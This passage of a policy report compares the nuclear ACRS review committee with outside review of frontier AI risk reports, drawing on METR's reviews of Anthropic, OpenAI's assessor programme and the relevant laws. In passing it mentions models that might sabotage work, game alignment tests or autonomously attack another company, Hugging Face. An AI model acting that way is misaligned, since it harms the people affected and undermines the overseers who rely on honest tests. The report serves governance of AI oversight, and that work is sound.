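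The Commission would probably ask for a review of a design this unusual even if H.R. 9613 became law. It would have less reason to ask for a review of the tenth copy of the same reactor, even one on a site with an unusual hazard. At present the committee would have to report on the tenth copy too, and anyone living near it could read the report.

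## External review of frontier AI risk reports today

Congress decided which reactor applications the ACRS must review and who may read its reports, but AI companies make most of these decisions themselves for frontier models. Some have still let outsiders see a good deal. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models. Since October 2025, it has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its Claude models. The terms of those reviews have varied considerably, even within a single year.

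### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and the riskier ones it uses only internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors.

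The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, to two years' progress in one, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if models had been improving ninefold a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

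Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The second condition is harder for management to avoid, because the board or the trust can declare a report significantly redacted even if the chief executive disagrees. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also let the trust request a review of any risk report. This power is the closest the policy comes to a duty to refer, although a review requested by the trust may stay private.

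Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The rules on external review don't mention fees. They advise against reviewers whose success depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned most of its income from AI developers might still qualify.

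The reviewers receive the whole report, except anything Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, so no single reviewer has to read all of it. The company expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, which is a much weaker promise than giving them access to its data or employees.

Reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and where they disagree. They also recommend ways to reduce the risks and assess the redactions, including whether any redacted passage bears on a disagreement, so readers can learn that a passage matters without seeing it. Anthropic asks for the findings in a public report within 30 days. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but they may publish anything else, including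 complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The rules don't specify who settles disputes over what is confidential.

They also don't require Anthropic to respond to its reviewers. In each risk report, the company must discuss changes in its safeguards and any safety goals it missed, but it doesn't have to address the previous reviewers' recommendations.

The review also comes late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. By then, the chief executive has approved the report, and many of the models it covers are already on sale. The ACRS, by contrast, reports on a reactor before the Commission issues the permit. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

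### OpenAI, Google and METR's joint pilot

The second version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI has since described its plans for outside assessment in separate documents.

In September OpenAI published a set of principles. It wants assessors to examine its safety cases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it states the assumptions and the remaining risk. It is similar to a risk report, though it may cover one stage of work, such as training. Assessors would check the evidence and whether teams had kept to the conditions in the safety case.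 Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions, which would give them less power than a veto, provided the assessor can refuse.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company. The programme has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and the period between a finding and its publication.

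Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the software company Hugging Face. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers found the programme much narrower than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has a list of approved OpenAI employees, and if anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

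OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. These arrangements may be enough for checking a claim OpenAI has already made. They are less suited to an employee who has noticed a problem and cannot get colleagues to listen, like the NRC inspector who spent five months trying to raise the Davis-Besse incident.

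Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework had no rule on outside review of risk reports. In early 2026, Google did join Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from the companies' internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, unlike in earlier arrangements. But a company could drop out without the public being told, and METR acknowledges it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

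| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What starts a review | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | A heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, or a request from the trust | Reviewer may not reveal confidential information |
| OpenAI's principles and pilot, September to November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own programme | Time to fix problems first; may request redactions |
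| METR's joint pilot, early 2026 | Each company agreed to work with METR | Agreement with METR | No right to approve the industry-level report |

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for its longest assessment there, which ended in October, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and free use. METR therefore doesn't depend on fees from the companies it reviews, but it does need their goodwill to get access, whereas ACRS members don't need the applicant's goodwill because the applicant needs a permit.

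### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

Anthropic first tried external review of a risk report in 2025, as practice for duties it expected to take on later. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether the company's models might, acting on their own, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". On 28 October Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own employees and one by METR.

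METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic shared drafts with and without the redactions, along with other internal material. METR could therefore compare the public version with what Anthropic had written internally. It commented on the drafts, and both the report and the review were revised before publication. The reviewers agreed with the report's overall conclusion but had reservations about parts of the argument.

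METR acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it warned that the process would not withstand a company that tried to game it. Seeing a full report is useful only if the report is honest, and METR had limited means of checking that. The ACRS has a similar problem with an applicant's safety analysis, but the NRC's staff have already examined that analysis and can demand more information, whereas METR had no regulator's evaluation to start from.

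The next review shows how Anthropic has tended to reply. In February 2026 the company published a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February, then a revised one it received on 3 March. It published both reviews on 12 March, with an appendix on the differences between them. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had shown it a draft of the in-house review and five passages missing from the public report, and had answered more than two dozen questions.

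Anthropic in effect answered the criticism by revising the report. This can be better than a letter of reply because it changes the document people rely on. But the public can see what the reviewer achieved only if someone preserves the earlier version and the earlier criticism, as METR did here. METR also expected Anthropic to make equivalent changes to the public report and promised a further review if the final text affected its opinion, but it had no other way to hold the company to the revision.

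METR used the same two-stage method in May to review a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section argued that models automating AI research posed little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. A vote on the conclusion alone would have recorded only the agreement. The criticism matters because the next report might use the same weak argument for a more dangerous model.

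The May review also exposed a gap in the rules on redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the public could see only in summary, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey of how employees used the models. METR knew some of this evidence from other work with the company, and it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when redactions hide important information, but this requirement may not apply to evidence that was never in the report.

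### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) on very different terms. The report is long and includes a review of one section by Claude, Anthropic's own model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

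Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. These terms were much stricter than those in Anthropic's policy, which lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future.

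Anthropic's veto limits what readers can conclude from the review, even though Anthropic did not use it. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed. The AEC had the same power over the committee's Fermi report in 1956 until Thomas Murray read the report's conclusions to Congress. When reviews are subject to a veto, the most critical ones may never be published, even if this one was entirely frank.

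METR had far more access for its work on automated research. Several of its staff, together equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and employees' use of AI. On 5 November, METR published a review of the relevant section of the risk report and a separate independent assessment.

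METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR independently estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The policy's threshold of 2 falls within that interval, so it is unclear from the data whether Anthropic had reached it. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the estimate fell to 1.4.

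The public version of the risk report sounded more certain than the private one. In the public version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

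Both versions of the report put the best estimate below the threshold, so the public version was not false. But it left out how close to the threshold the company thought it might be, on a question that affects whether an outside review is compulsory. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out. The disclosure is the best evidence so far that a published outside review can add something to a company's own report.

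Anthropic had no veto this time, but it could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

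Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, but it is also about safety if faster development is the danger. The ACRS rarely faces this conflict. An applicant may want to hide the details of a fuel from competitors, but members can usually write that the tests were inadequate without describing how to make the fuel. At Anthropic, evidence of how fast research is going may reveal how to speed it up.

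Readers still learned METR's conclusions, how uncertain those conclusions were, and how much they depended on evidence readers could not see, but readers could not check the reasoning. Even so, NPR reports that METR's assessment raised concern about companies using AI to build more powerful AI, and that some people called for new regulation.

Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. If Anthropic has concluded that its models crossed the threshold for automated research, it must now send any significantly redacted report on them to an outside reviewer.

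The reviews have also tended to come out well after the reports. METR's 2025 review came out the same day as Anthropic's report, but the March 2026 reviews took about a month, the May review more than two months, and the two reviews of the August report at least seven and nine weeks. Longer access explains some of the delay, and the November assessment was worth waiting for. But Anthropic publishes a new report every three to six months and may release new models in between, so a late review may describe models the company has already replaced.

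### What the law requires

Some duties to publish exist, but they mainly cover a company's own account of its risks. Most are too recent for anyone to judge how well they work.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As passed, it applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

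A Californian can therefore find out that a company used outside evaluators, but California's law does not require the company to hire any or to publish what they wrote. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions, whereas Section 182b makes an exception only for security classification. Summaries of risks from models that a company uses internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

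One provision of SB 53 could give a voluntary promise some force. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that promised in that framework to publish an outside review could therefore break the law by not publishing one. But Anthropic says in its policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. The separation is not complete, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on input from external experts. Still, a promise is harder to enforce if the company keeps it out of the document that the law covers.

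New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. Like that law, it concentrates on the developer's own framework and disclosures. New York also wanted safety incidents reported faster, within 72 hours, but an incident report does not provide an outsider's opinion of a risk report.

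The European Union comes closer to requiring outside review. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

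Each signatory also sends a model report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, and must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. Under the code, the evaluators control the publication of their own findings, so the AI Office may see outside criticism that is never made public. Signatories publish a summary of their own report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. This arrangement resembles the AEC's offer to let Congress read the Fermi report in confidence, except that the AI Office can act on what it reads.

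The US federal government has relied on a voluntary accord that the White House made with AI companies in September. To carry it out, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards those auditors may have to apply. Neither deadline covers publication of the audits.

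## Which parts of the arrangement could carry over to AI

No published work seems to compare the ACRS with outside review of AI companies' risk reports, so this report infers the comparison from two separate records. The closest parallel is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which models AI oversight on another nuclear body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board advises the Department of Energy on the government's own nuclear weapons sites. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear, chemicals and health care, but its subject is how to make AI companies more secure, not who should check a company's judgement about risk.

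The nuclear arrangement has five features that an AI company or a legislature could copy separately. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Feature | Case that best shows its effect | Strength of the evidence | What could supply it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker with power over the applicant | Dresden and Indian Point, 1966 | Strong, and similar in several cases | A law; in part, a customer's or insurer's conditions |
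| Compulsory referral | Perry and Clinton, 2025 | Strong that optional reviews can lapse; weak on what the lost reviews would have found | A contract or framework if the company is willing; otherwise a law |
| Publication | Fermi, 1956 | Strong for what outsiders learn; mixed for safety decisions | A contract |
| A standing body that can choose its topics | NuScale, 2020 to 2025 | Moderate | A long contract with guaranteed access, or a law |
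| A written answer | Containment pressure, 2011 | Moderate for exposing a disagreement; weak for changing the result | A contract or a framework |

### What each feature contributed

The regulator's power over the applicant mattered in more cases than any other feature of the arrangement. The committee never had any power of its own, but companies listened to it because they needed a permit from the agency it advised. General Electric and Westinghouse improved emergency cooling at Dresden and Indian Point while the owners were waiting for permits. Manufacturers accepted better inspection of pressure vessels once the staff made it a condition of a permit, and NuScale added boron baskets to a design that still needed approval. The committee achieved much less in the dispute over containment pressure, where the reactors already had licences.

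A contract cannot fully reproduce this, because a company can refuse to sign or renew one it finds too demanding. Mitch and colleagues describe a partial substitute, in which AI developers would need a federal authorisation before selling to the government. This would apply only to companies that want the government's business, and officials might keep the requirements modest to avoid putting them off. Insurers could also refuse to cover AI developers that had no published outside review. In 1957, according to Bowen and colleagues, congressional staff noted that the insurance industry considered the committee's continued existence an "integral component" of private cover for reactors.

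Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in its industry-wide recommendations, which say the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. A body with that job would be closer to the NRC than to the ACRS.

The licence renewals at Perry and Clinton show how quickly referral for review can end when no statute requires it. The NRC exempted Perry from review within seven weeks of Trump's executive order. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report. METR reviewed two sections anyway, because Anthropic had agreed to a review.

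A company framework can make referral compulsory, but only until the company changes the framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while Congress last substantially changed the committee's statutory duties in 1962.

Publication is easier to arrange, because the reviewer needs only the company's permission. The Fermi report gave the unions and Congress material they would not otherwise have had, but it did not stop the permit. Publication seems to have had a larger effect at Bodega Bay, but there the staff's report damaged the project, not the committee's. The committee's warnings that reactors might fail to shut down in an emergency were public from the start, but the rule addressing this still took 15 years.

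A standing body is valuable mainly because its members can come back to a question. In 2025 the committee reviewed the problems it had left open with NuScale five years earlier and recorded what the company had done about each. A reviewer hired for one report might not know what to ask. METR is beginning to build this kind of knowledge at Anthropic, and its May 2026 review drew on non-public information from an earlier one.

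OpenAI has a standing Safety Advisory Group, whose rules are quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under those rules, the group reviews the evidence before each release that OpenAI's framework covers and gives the company's leaders recommendations with reasons. It can also recommend longer-term changes. This is quite close to the committee's job, but the group is part of the company it advises.

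Freedom to choose topics matters because some hazards don't belong to any one application. The committee's 1965 letter on pressure vessels addressed one such hazard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a possible equivalent for AI. Companies report how their models do on tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests. That problem could affect every developer's risk report, and no developer has a particular reason to raise it. An independent reviewer can write about it without permission, but would need access to several companies to judge how serious it is.

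The containment pressure dispute is the best evidence that written answers are useful. The committee lost, but anyone can see why from the staff's paper and the commissioners' written votes. An answer can also lack substance, as when the staff told the committee in 2020 that they acknowledged its viewpoint on NuScale. A company could easily promise to answer its reviewers by adding one sentence to its framework, but Anthropic has not yet done so.

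### When the company is also the decision-maker

The committee writes to a regulator that can refuse a licence. METR writes about Anthropic's judgement, and Anthropic decides how to respond. The early committee was somewhere between the two, because the AEC promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. The commissioners wanted the Fermi reactor built and let construction go ahead despite the committee's doubts. An AI company has an even stronger reason to go ahead, since it earns money from the model under review.

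Publication therefore matters more for AI than for reactors today. If the committee wrote to the NRC in private, the agency could still delay a permit, but a private letter to an AI company might reach only the people whose judgement it criticises. Anthropic writes in its policy that it wants reviewers' conclusions to matter to the public and its employees, and it promises to show at least 200 employees the complete risk report. Those employees can compare what the company publishes with what it believes, but most cannot stop a release.

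Anthropic's board and trust come closest to being a separate decision-maker. Both must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger competitors are creating anyway. This requirement could give a critical outside review some force. But under the current timetable, they may see the report before the reviewer has finished, so they could approve it without reading the criticism.

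### Unsettled standards and dangerous details

ACRS members can often check a design against a rule, such as the 2,200°F limit on fuel cladding temperature. Cotra thinks "nascent" is a generous description of the science of losing control of AI. She writes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She worries that people are discussing audits before there are standards to audit against.

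*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in METR's work at Anthropic, the estimated speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the test results. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complicated work. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

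This is a good reason not to ask a reviewer for a simple pass or fail. It is a weaker argument against having a review at all, because reactor standards were also immature when the committee started. AI reviewers can list the open questions instead of giving a verdict, as the committee did in its Fermi letter. Publishing their reasoning may help the field develop standards. Cotra makes a similar argument for publishing the evidence itself, because people cannot agree on standards if they must rely on judgements they cannot examine.

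Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. If a reviewer published a reliable way around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, anyone with an account could try it the same day. A weakness in a reactor is usually harder to exploit, because an attacker would need access to the plant. Often it is enough to delay publication until the company has fixed the problem. Delay will not work for information about how to build more capable models, which stays useful to competitors.

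Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's solution of giving outsiders deep access and having them publish reasoned conclusions. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. This is an improvement if the reviewer is independent, but the reviewer's terms of engagement deserve as much scrutiny as its findings.

### A risk report on the committee's timetable

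The committee spent more than four years on NuScale's first design and reported on the next version five years later, but AI companies replace models within months.

In the combined licence reviews, the committee took an average of 2.5 months to report on the staff's draft, and the staff took 1.4 months to reply, for a total of 3.9 months, or about 119 days. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models up to 15 July. The company's policy requires it to publish within 30 days of that date, so the example uses 14 August as the assumed publication date.

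| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Last day the report covers |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report |
| 29 October | Reviewer publishes its letter, after 2.5 months |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 14 November | Start of the period in which the next risk report is due |
| 11 December | Anthropic publishes its reply, after another 1.4 months |
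| 14 February 2027 | End of the period in which the next risk report is due |

By the time of the reply, the newest facts in the report would be almost five months old, and the company would have released a new version of its most capable models. The next risk report might already be out.

The first part of this timetable is realistic. METR's assessment of automated research at Anthropic also took about two and a half months (11 weeks), and METR published it a week after finishing. But the assessment covered only one of the subjects in the risk report, and it took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people, or about 27 person-weeks. The committee covers a whole reactor in a similar time because the NRC's staff have already spent months or years on the application.

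Reviewing every release separately would be much harder. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and announced the second upgrade since then in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), an average gap of about two and a half months. A reviewer would finish with one version about when the next came out, so the company would be replying to criticism of a model it had already replaced.

The gaps are even shorter if Anthropic's other models are included. Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February, a limited preview of Mythos on 7 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, so a new model came out at least every seven weeks or so. A review and reply would take 17 weeks, so on average two or three reviews would be in progress at any time, and the same few experts would probably have to work on all of them.

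Periodic reports suit this kind of review better. A company's models have much in common, including the company's computer security and its monitoring of what they do, so a reviewer can examine these once for all the models. The reviewer can also check what the company has done since the previous report.

Later reviews should also take less time. When Kairos applied to build a second Hermes plant with the same type of reactor, the committee took 1.4 months to write its letter and held about 19 hours of subcommittee meetings, compared with 3.1 months and 53 hours for the first plant. If a second review of a risk report were equally quick, the review and the reply would together take 2.8 months, which would just fit into the shortest interval between Anthropic's reports.

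Periodic review can miss a much more capable model that a company releases between two reports. In that case, Anthropic has to publish a separate risk analysis. A reviewer who already knew the company could write a short letter on that analysis, covering only what had changed.

None of this would give the public an outside opinion before a release, as Section 182b does before a construction permit. But a late review can still be useful for an AI model when it often would not be for a reactor, because a containment is hard to enlarge once it is built. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model within days, though it cannot recall a model that it has let people download or that somebody has stolen.

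### Whether publication costs candour

The old objections to publishing the committee's reports were that members would be less frank and experts would be harder to recruit. Both apply to AI, but not equally.

METR's published reviews are frank. In May 2026 METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's report. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It is hard to see what a franker review would have added on those points. Still, we can't rule out that publication affected the reviews, because nobody can compare them with what METR would have written in private.

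A more serious worry is that publication will make the company less candid. METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, and employees may be careful about what they tell a reviewer who will publish. The record so far is mildly encouraging, because METR gained both more access and more freedom to publish between its October and November reviews of the August report. But this evidence covers only one company during one autumn, and Anthropic still redacted heavily.

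Recruitment may be the bigger problem. The committee could draw on universities and national laboratories, while many of the people who best understand frontier models work for, or own shares in, the companies that build them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a trade-off between reviewers' independence and their expertise and time. Anthropic is working with a varied but small group: METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

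Publishing reviews probably adds little to this shortage, because the strict rules on shares and personal relationships already exclude many more people than publicity would. Reviewers who dislike publicity can also write as a group. In its 2020 letter on NuScale, the committee reported that members disagreed but did not name them, and METR published its November reviews under its own name.

### Whether review lends credibility without changing decisions

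A company can quote a favourable review and ignore the criticism in it. The president of Pacific Gas and Electric still cited the committee's support after he gave up on the Bodega Bay reactor. METR has agreed with the main conclusion of most of Anthropic's reports while criticising the arguments for it, and a busy reader may notice only the agreement. Even with outside reviewers, most of the evidence comes from the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports for improving transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

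The timing of Anthropic's November release seems to support this objection, but the company did not defy METR's review. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that the release was Anthropic's first since METR's assessment, which had come out four days before. METR had judged the risk from the July models to be low and had not asked the company to stop releasing new ones.

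Anthropic revised two reports in response to METR's reviews, and METR exposed the gap between the public and private versions of a third. There is no public evidence that a review has delayed a release or led to a new safeguard. The committee's record gives some reason for hope, because it lost the vote in the containment pressure dispute but still got better calculations. However, the NRC's staff had to answer the committee, and reactor owners needed the staff's approval.

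The objection is therefore strong when the company need not answer the review, but weaker when it must reply publicly to each recommendation. A rejection makes clear that the review was not an endorsement. If the company accepts a recommendation, the next reviewer can check six months later whether it has done the work.

### A model clause

A minimal clause would cover publication, redaction and reply. A company could put it into a contract or a framework in roughly these words:

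1. The reviewer publishes its letter, with any dissenting comments, within 75 days of receiving the risk report. The company cannot veto it.
2. The company may remove a detail only if the law forbids its release, or if publication would help someone cause serious harm or would reveal a specific trade secret. It may not remove a conclusion, a recommendation or a statement that evidence was missing. The reviewer marks each removal, says whether it agrees with the reason, and restores the passage when the reason no longer applies.
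3. Within 45 days of the letter, the company publishes its answer to each recommendation, with reasons. If it has not decided, it gives a date by which it will.

The two deadlines add up to 120 days, almost the same as the nuclear averages. The last part of the third rule fills a gap in 10 CFR 2.809, which sets no deadline for a decision.

These rules would have done nothing for the committee's 1966 draft on core melting. It was not a report on an application, and the members agreed not to send it. A fourth rule could deal with both problems:

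4. The reviewer may write about any hazard in the company's models, whether or not a risk report mentions it. If it drops a draft that the company has seen, it publishes the subject and the reason within 30 days.

On 8 September 1966, the commissioners asked the committee to hold back its letter. Under this rule, outsiders would have known by about 8 October that the members had drafted a warning about core melting and the AEC had asked them to wait, a year before the Ergen report came out. A stricter rule would require the reviewer to publish the draft itself, but reviewers might then stop showing drafts to the company and lose the chance to correct mistakes. Neither rule would reveal a warning that reviewers decided not to write down.

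The recent limits on referral expose another weakness. A company could obey all four rules and simply send the reviewer nothing, much as the Commission could under Harshbarger's bill. A fifth rule is therefore necessary:

5. The company sends the reviewer every risk report, complete, on the day it goes to the board. Only the reviewer may decide that a report needs no detailed review, and it explains why in a short public letter. The company gives a year's public notice before it weakens or ends any of these rules.

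A year's notice would have kept the reviews at Perry and Clinton going until at least May 2026, a year after Trump signed the order. A company determined to end its review could still do so, but the notice would give people time to object while the reviewer still had access.

The second rule is the hardest to get right. Anthropic could argue that the evidence it removed in November was a trade secret, or that publishing it would speed up a dangerous race, and either argument might be correct. The clause would let METR disagree in public but not publish the evidence. Only someone else with access to the complete text, such as a regulator or a court, could settle the dispute.

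Enforcement also depends on where the clause appears. If it is in a contract, the reviewer would have to sue a company whose cooperation it needs for its next review. California could enforce it against a large developer under SB 53, but only if the developer chose to put it in the framework the law covers. A legislature would have to put the clause into law to bind a developer that does not want outside reviewers.
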